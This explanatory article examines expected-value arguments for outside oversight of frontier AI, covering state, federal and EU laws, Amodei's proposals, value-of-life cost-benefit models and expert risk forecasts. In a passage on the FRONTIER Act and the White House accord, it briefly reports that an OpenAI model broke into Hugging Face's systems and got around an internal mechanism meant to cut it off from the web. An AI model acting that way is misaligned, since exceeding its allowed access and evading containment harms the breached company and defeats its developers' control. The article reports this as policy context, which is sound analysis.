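# Expected-value arguments for external oversight of frontier AI development

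## The argument and the terms it uses

Expected-value arguments for external oversight of frontier AI hold that advanced AI could do so much harm that even a small chance of it justifies checks on the companies building it, and that someone other than those companies should do the checking. People apply the same reasoning to dams and airliners, where they consider it worth spending money to reduce a remote chance of a terrible loss. Critics reply that nobody knows the chance of harm from AI well enough to calculate with it, that regulators would do little to lower it, or that oversight would delay the benefits of AI and shut out newcomers. Some developers support oversight, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules on companies like his.

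Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause very large harm.
2. The probability of that harm is not negligible.
3. Expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, should guide policy.
4. Developers would bear too little of the harm to take enough care on their own.
5. Outside oversight would lower the probability by enough to repay its costs.

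Most public argument is about how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. People who agreed on both could still disagree about whether a regulator is justified. If developers bore all the losses from a disaster, they would already have reason to spend as much on safety as it is worth. And if inspectors cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, inspection costs money without preventing harm.

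### Definitions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. The models that meet this definition change as AI improves, which is awkward in a statute, so lawmakers have looked for firmer definitions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The European Union's AI Act refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can also amend the EU law's thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

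External oversight means checks on a developer by a body it does not control, such as a regulator, a court, an insurer or an independent evaluator. A company's own safety team, however good, and its board committees fall outside the definition. An auditor that the company chooses and pays is a common borderline case.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $5. Harms count as negative values. To include deaths in such a sum, analysts must assign them a dollar value. American regulators use about $10 million for each expected death prevented, a figure called the value of a statistical life.

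Philosophers and legislators use "catastrophe" for very different things. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California's law sets the threshold at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar threshold of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also requires that the model contributed materially by helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing what amounts to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Anyone who defends these laws by pointing to extinction is therefore defending rules that also apply to far smaller disasters.

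### What oversight has to achieve

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. A safety rule is worth $100 billion only if it brings that chance down to zero. A rule that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.9% reduces the expected harm by 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If that rule costs $20 billion, society should turn it down, even though the total expected harm is five times the price.

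So the quantity that matters is the risk reduction multiplied by the harm. If p₀ is the probability without the rule, p₁ the probability with it, and H the size of the harm, the rule's benefit is

(p₀ − p₁) × H.

The formula uses only the difference between the two probabilities, so a rule that lowered the risk from 50% to 49.9% would also be worth $10 billion. The starting probability limits how large the reduction can be, since a 1% risk can fall by at most one percentage point. Someone who thinks disaster is likely could therefore hope for a larger reduction. But a high estimate of the danger is not evidence that a particular rule would lower it.

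Oversight is worth having if the expected harm it removes exceeds the sum of its compliance costs, the cost of delay (the benefits lost because the technology arrives later), the cost of entrenchment (the stronger position of established firms against their rivals) and any new risks it creates. Dividing those costs by the size of the harm gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest reduction that would justify the measure. If oversight costs $5 billion in all and the harm is $10 trillion, the break-even figure is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the harm is a single $1 billion incident, the threshold used in the statutes, the same oversight would cost more than it saved even if the incident were otherwise certain and oversight prevented it. To break even, it would have to prevent several such incidents or reduce the chance of a much larger one.

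The test should compare a rule with what would have happened without it, so precautions that developers had already taken do not count as benefits of the rule. Some oversight makes a disaster less severe without changing its probability, as when a prompt incident report lets other companies fix the same flaw. In that case, the benefit is the expected harm without the measure minus the expected harm with it.

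The FRONTIER Act already uses a different form of expected-value reasoning. Under the bill, evaluators would judge whether a developer's safeguards reach an "acceptable" level, which Trahan's office defines as mitigation adequate to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares totals, so a model with $300 billion of expected benefits and $100 billion of expected harm would pass. If a further safeguard costing $1 billion would reduce the expected harm to $90 billion, it would plainly be worth buying, but this wording would not require the developer to buy it.

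### The forms oversight takes in December 2026

Disclosure is the mildest form of oversight and the one most firmly established in law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety and security protocols and creates a way for companies and members of the public to report major safety incidents to the state (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, follows the same model. Both laws require developers to publish frameworks for managing frontier risks and to report safety incidents to state officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, of 2026, with these transparency laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state measures with the EU's rules and finds that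 they are converging on published safety frameworks but still differ in definitions and scope.

Publishing a framework lowers risk only through what other people do with the information, and that depends on whether the framework is good. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) therefore wants a federal law to hold each framework to a minimum standard and have independent bodies verify that the company complies, in addition to making development visible to the government.

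In the European Union, the AI Act is binding law, and only the Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models, which include a duty to report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that these guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice is not binding either, but companies can sign and follow its safety and security chapter to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed.

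The United States has no federal counterpart, only voluntary arrangements. According to the think tank Third Way, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests models and works on deeper checks with some developers that agree to them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers could also give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, for review by various administration officials. The arrangement apparently omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include several of the models that most worry Washington, from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the review would remove less risk than its coverage of American companies might suggest.

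The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go much further than any of this. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The largest developers would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continually assess the company's risk controls and could see unredacted records at any time, which is the closest the bill comes to embedding evaluators in a company. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

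The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at any hearing. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. Because the developer would hire its own verifier, the bill also provides for a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are of the AI industry.

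In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the statutes it means. Overriding state law has been the most contested part of the project from the start. An earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages drew heavy criticism for it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill. The override in that draft would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the override and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. If the federal law displaces state laws, the general test should count only the risk reduction it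 adds to theirs.

The bill has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September committee session and for new language on containing models, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.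 The provisions described above are from the July version. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Meanwhile, the White House has favored a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord recommends that developers have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports and see that problems get fixed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety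 accord*). Three of these four safeguards are internal to the company, and the company appoints the external auditor.

The six firms already followed several of these practices, so the accord reduces risk by less than its list of safeguards suggests. Such safeguards can also fail. Deutscher notes OpenAI's August disclosure that the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got around an internal mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

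Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It is the strongest form of oversight short of a halt, and none of these American measures provides for it. The closest is the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model's development, which requires a finding of imminent danger. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, asked for tests and a power to block releases in his June essay and turned to pacing in later essays.

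### A developer's statement of the argument

Amodei's essay contains most of the five premises, though it doesn't estimate the probability of the disasters or the cost of the remedy. He writes that Anthropic already saw in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, or misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity, but that nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, hoping the evidence they produced would allow more precise legislation later.

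By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in his view had shown frontier AI to be a real danger to cybersecurity, including that of banks and critical infrastructure. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. He also worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to companies or governments.

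Amodei bases his remedy on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test each model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would confine that power to the four named risks and add protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which implicitly acknowledges that oversight can create risks of its own.

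He would go further if the danger grew. Aircraft-style rules might be too weak if the most powerful systems came to resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". He does not say what should replace those rules, and he thinks it would be a mistake to legislate for that stage now. His reason comes from Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a rigid list of requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Under the general test, such a list has a high compliance cost and reduces risk only a little.

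The same worry applies, less severely, to the rules he wants today. People who certify aircraft have a century of accidents to learn from and a mature science of why wings and engines fail, while people who test AI models have a few years of incidents and methods that are still changing. The analogy with aviation shows what good oversight might look like, but not that AI examiners would be as good at finding faults.

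In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) considers regulating how people use AI within a country broadly feasible and already under way, but argues that structural constraints weaken traditional approaches to regulating development at the global frontier. This objection targets premise 5 and is compatible with Amodei's view of the danger. A national regulator can refuse landing rights to a foreign airliner, but it has no comparable power over a model in a foreign data center. Amodei proposes that democracies coordinate their rules and draw other countries into a coalition by making membership attractive. The amount of risk that one country's oversight removes would then depend partly on how many others join.

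## Putting a value on a catastrophe

The harm at issue is mostly death on a very large scale. Several economists and philosophers have applied the value of a statistical life, which regulators use for small risks, to catastrophes that AI might cause.

### How regulators price a risk of death

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that analysts estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000 in a year. Some analysts use surveys, while others study what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European ones tend to rely on surveys. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10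 million to prevent one expected death.

Most writers on AI value a statistical life at a round $10 million, which is now on the low side. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

The method gives enormous figures for catastrophes because it multiplies the value of one life by the number of expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans is 3.4 million expected deaths, which at $10 million each comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. That figure includes nothing extra for the horror of mass death. The method also assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times larger, which is doubtful. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may not have $100,000 to avoid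 a 1-in-100 risk.

Official support for the method has also weakened. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered its earlier valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported that W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped develop the government's method, called a zero value for lives saved unprecedented. The value of preventing deaths from AI is surely even more uncertain, so the agency's reasoning would exclude it too. But an analyst who leaves a benefit out of the sum in effect estimates it at zero, which is harder to defend than a rough figure.

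### Jones's calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two, which is below the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers. A person whose life is valued at $10 million would pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove the risk. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, which is about $85,000, but it is easier to justify given that the $10 million covers perhaps forty remaining years of life. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate if the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years.

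The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove the whole risk. Jones built a model to find the best amount to spend when money removes only part of it.

In the model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. Consumption brings satisfaction now, written u(c). Mitigation lowers δ(x), the probability of extinction at the end of the period. If extinction doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of life, worth V, which the model discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. The person therefore chooses x to make

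u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

as large as possible, subject to c + x = y.

At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation would gain nothing. The satisfaction that the dollar would bring as consumption, u′(c), equals the reduction in risk it would buy multiplied by the value of surviving, −δ′(x) × βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives Jones's main formula:

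s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of remaining life, measured in years of present consumption.

Jones uses cautious numbers to calculate a lower bound. Average consumption in the United States was $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that spending 1% more would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The best share of GDP to spend is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8%.

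The 180 rests on decades of research into wages and safety, but the 0.01 is a guess. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the paper's discussant, put two question marks over that step in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

For his full results Jones replaces the guess with a curve. He assumes that half of the 1% risk would remain however much anyone spent, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A year's GDP would thus cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With ten years to prepare, the best spending comes out at 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

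| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in a third.

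Those zeros arise when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. By Jones's rule of thumb, the best spending is zero if effectiveness, multiplied by the number of years of spending and by willingness to pay, is less than 1. Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the baseline. Willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's GDP, the value of the lives that the removable half of the risk puts in danger. With ten years of spending, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best spending would be zero.

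### A problem with the large percentages

The model's baseline result, which is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years (1.58 years' GDP in total), is hard to reconcile with the value it places on a life. Spending one year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which at $10 million per life is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person $85,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the whole ten-year period as one unit of consumption, but values remaining life at about 120 single years of consumption (the 180, reduced because the danger is ten years off). It therefore compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with only one year's worth of lost consumption. In ten-year units, remaining life is worth about 12. The rule of thumb then gives 0.3 instead of Jones's 3, and the best spending in the baseline is zero. The same correction would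 raise the share of simulations in which the best spending is zero, and would change the lower bound to 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year for a decade.

The $100,000 is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the length of the period. But the case for spending now depends much more on whether the spending reduces the risk. On the baseline curve, even the first dollar of mitigation returns only about 41 cents. That curve probably understates the effect of early spending, because it makes the first dollar only 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar would be if an entire year's GDP were spent. Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and a field that small probably still has some useful, inexpensive work left to do. Spending a few billion dollars could therefore be well worth it even if spending 15.8%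 of GDP would be a very bad use of money.

Jones told Gilson (2026), "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but he thought it was far larger than present spending and at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His August 2025 slides describe a third of that, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. Either sum could be right, but showing that would require evidence about particular safety measures.

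### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he reasons, comparable spending could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

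Lashkari praised the paper as "admirably bold" but thought the parallel with Covid was weaker than that. Covid killed identifiable people, and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suggested a comparison with climate change, which the United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigating and preventing. Jones's minimum of 1% would therefore put spending on AI safety at about the same level as spending on a problem whose probabilities are better understood.

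Lashkari also asked about catastrophes that kill nobody. AI might cause mass unemployment or concentrate political power in a few hands. A permanent loss of self-government would count as an existential catastrophe, but a method based on the value of a statistical life counts only deaths, so it would value the harm at zero.

### The price that asteroid spending implies

US spending on defense against asteroids, another threat to everyone, suggests a much lower price. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) worked out how much the country seems to pay per life.

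Chevalier estimated that without any defenses, the chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million per year, or 24 in a million over ten years. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid, and she guessed that the agency's program had halved the ten-year risk, a reduction of 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation. The program cost at most about $3 billion, or around $750,000 per expected life saved.

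Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Chevalier and Jones presented, reported Chevalier's figure as an alternative to the usual $10 million. With it, the willingness to pay to avoid a 1% risk falls from $100,000 to $7,500. The drop is a little smaller on a like-for-like basis, because Chevalier compares her figure with $7.5 million, the value Jones gives a life ten years from now. $7,500 is still large, nearly a tenth of a year's GDP per head, but it makes measures that only partly work much harder to justify.

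Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may correctly describe what a society ought to spend, but argues that real governments spend far less. She does not conclude that lives are worth $750,000. Her estimate assumes that each further dollar would have bought as much safety as the last. Without that assumption, low spending may only mean that no further protection was available to buy, just as buying a $20 smoke alarm doesn't show that the buyer places a low value on life.

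Chevalier suggests several explanations for the gap. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, in which case $10 million is the wrong price. Or they may care a great deal but struggle to judge tiny probabilities. Polling favors this second explanation, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not take on asteroid defense. Governments may also leave the job to each other. During Covid, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, but deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Few countries outside the United States and Europe spend anything meaningful on it. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that ignores the risk can also profit from the technology.

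*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses an economic model to identify another possible reason for low spending on prevention. People who expect humanity to end soon have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing that end. Low spending could therefore result from the danger itself. So although the asteroid figure is good evidence of what democracies will pay for, it is rather poor evidence of what their citizens' lives are worth.

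### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's without a model of optimal spending. They ask whether a ten-year package of measures covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI would pass the test that the US government already applies to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

They put the cost at under $400 billion and claim that the package would lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

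1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
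4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and by a wider margin on less cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or about 20 times the cost.

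The conclusion depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 figure. To support it, they ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this "a low bar", and it may be, but the judgment rests on intuition rather than measurement. The figure also makes each dollar about twenty times as effective as it is in Jones's baseline, which is why their package pays for itself and his does not. At Chevalier's $750,000 per life, with their other cautious assumptions unchanged, the benefit would be about $69 billion, far less than the package would cost.

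Nearly all of the itemized spending is for protection against pandemics, including about $122 billion for a system that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance together get up to $10 billion. The benefits of the whole package could therefore exceed its cost even if the AI spending achieved nothing, or fall short of it even if the AI spending was worthwhile.

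Readers of the chapter in draft objected that a good average return does not justify the whole package. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government should keep spending only until the last dollar brings a dollar of benefits. Suppose the best $200 billion of the package produced $500 billion of benefits and the other $200 billion produced $146 billion. The whole package would still return $646 billion, but the government should fund only the first $200 billion. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that measures against the same threat can make each other less valuable.

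They reply that the $646 billion comes from combining several cautious assumptions. They rounded the cost up from about $320 billion, assumed that all of it came at the start and all the benefit at the end, and counted no benefit from preventing smaller disasters. They think each measure would plausibly pass on its own with more realistic numbers. The reply works if the average return is around twenty to one, because a measure with a tenth of that return would still pass. But that ratio depends on the 0.5-point reduction, which is as much a matter of judgment as the 0.1.

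The result also doesn't hold for every country. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at a fifth of the American figure would count only one twenty-fifth of the benefit, so the same package would fail a cost-benefit test there. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the costs, since each would gain from the others' safety. More measures would then be worth funding, provided the countries could agree.

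### Counting future generations

Counting people who have not yet been born produces far larger sums than any of these. Longtermist philosophers hold that the main loss in an extinction would be the future it prevented. Shulman and Thornley cite Nick Bostrom's work and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* as leading statements of the view. The usual argument has three premises: an enormous number of people could live in the future, their lives would probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better.

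Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives and that each is worth $10 million, the same as a life today. The loss would be $10 quintillion. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American GDP. Almost any precaution would pass a cost-benefit test that used these values, and Shulman and Thornley object that almost any sacrifice would too.

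Shulman and Thornley write that under such a policy, governments could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, or build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilization and never leave. To fund this, governments could raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that it "could not be adopted and maintained by a democratic government". They add that many people reject the premise that leaving future generations unborn would be an overwhelming loss.

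A longtermist can reply that voters' unwillingness to pay doesn't determine what the future is worth. Elected leaders have sometimes acted on moral grounds before the public was ready, and later generations have admired them for it. This seems right about ethics, but the longtermist calculation is also a poor guide to policy. It would justify nearly everything, so a government cannot use it to choose between a good safety rule and a bad one. Shulman and Thornley propose a compromise in which governments count whatever citizens are willing to give for the sake of the future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

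Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already living in 2025. Counting only those people reduces their $646 billion figure to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Jones leaves future generations out of his baseline. When he adds one generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, though the mismatch of units affects both figures.

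Counting only people alive today mainly changes which disasters matter most. A longtermist considers an event that kills everyone vastly worse than one that kills 5 billion and leaves survivors to rebuild, but it is less than twice as bad if only existing people count. Refuges become much less valuable because they would save few people now alive, and preventing smaller disasters becomes more important. The cures and higher incomes that AI might bring to people alive today also count for more against the risk of catastrophe, a trade-off that Jones studied in an earlier paper.

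### From spending to oversight

Jones argues for spending money, as do Shulman and Thornley, but a government could spend it without overseeing anyone. It could give $100 billion to safety researchers and leave every developer free to ignore the results. Jones does not say who should spend the money or on what, although he raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

Oversight can slow AI development as well as require spending on safety. Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. Lashkari made a related criticism of Jones's model, which separates spending on safety from the pace of AI development and takes income as given. Most of the proposals Lashkari examined for reducing catastrophic risk would affect development itself. If a safety rule delays a useful model by six months, the main loss may be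 the benefits the model would have provided in that time, which Jones's calculation omits.

The value of a statistical life gives H, the size of the harm. The lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million each, or about $255 trillion at Chevalier's price. Even at the lower figure, a very small reduction in risk could justify a rule with a substantial cost. The rule would still have to produce that reduction, and at a lower cost than a research grant or a tax on chips.

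## How likely the harm is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The argument's second premise is that the probability of catastrophe is not negligible. Analysts can assess this probability by asking experts and forecasters for a figure, by modeling how the catastrophe would happen, or by looking at what AI systems have done in tests and accidents. Nearly all the percentages in public debate come from asking experts and forecasters.

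### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

In an early survey, estimates of the risk from AI depended heavily on who was asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey, which went to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and drew 170 responses. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do most jobs as well as a typical person, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 18% to the worst, an existential catastrophe. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among the most-cited authors in AI.

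In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another 661 answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

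An event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the second median should have been no higher than the first. It was higher partly because people answer in round numbers. In the first group 47% answered 10% or more, and in the second 51% did, which moved the median from 5% to 10%. Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

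Only 15% of the people invited took part, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. That compares well with 4% for another large survey of AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Still, the 47% of respondents who answered 10% or more amount to only 7% of everyone invited, and nobody knows what the 85% who didn't take part think. Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question among the audience at a public event at Harvard.

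Tournaments try to improve on surveys by making people explain and defend their forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and could earn money by persuading others. Few people changed their minds. Some participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and the rest were experts on AI or other dangers. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above.

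Both groups gave higher figures for a lesser catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Their medians were 2.13% and 12%, according to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and domain experts at 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy did not correlate significantly with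 their estimates of long-term risk. The results weaken any low estimate of risk that relied on slow AI progress, but they do not show whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would get an overall estimate of 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%).

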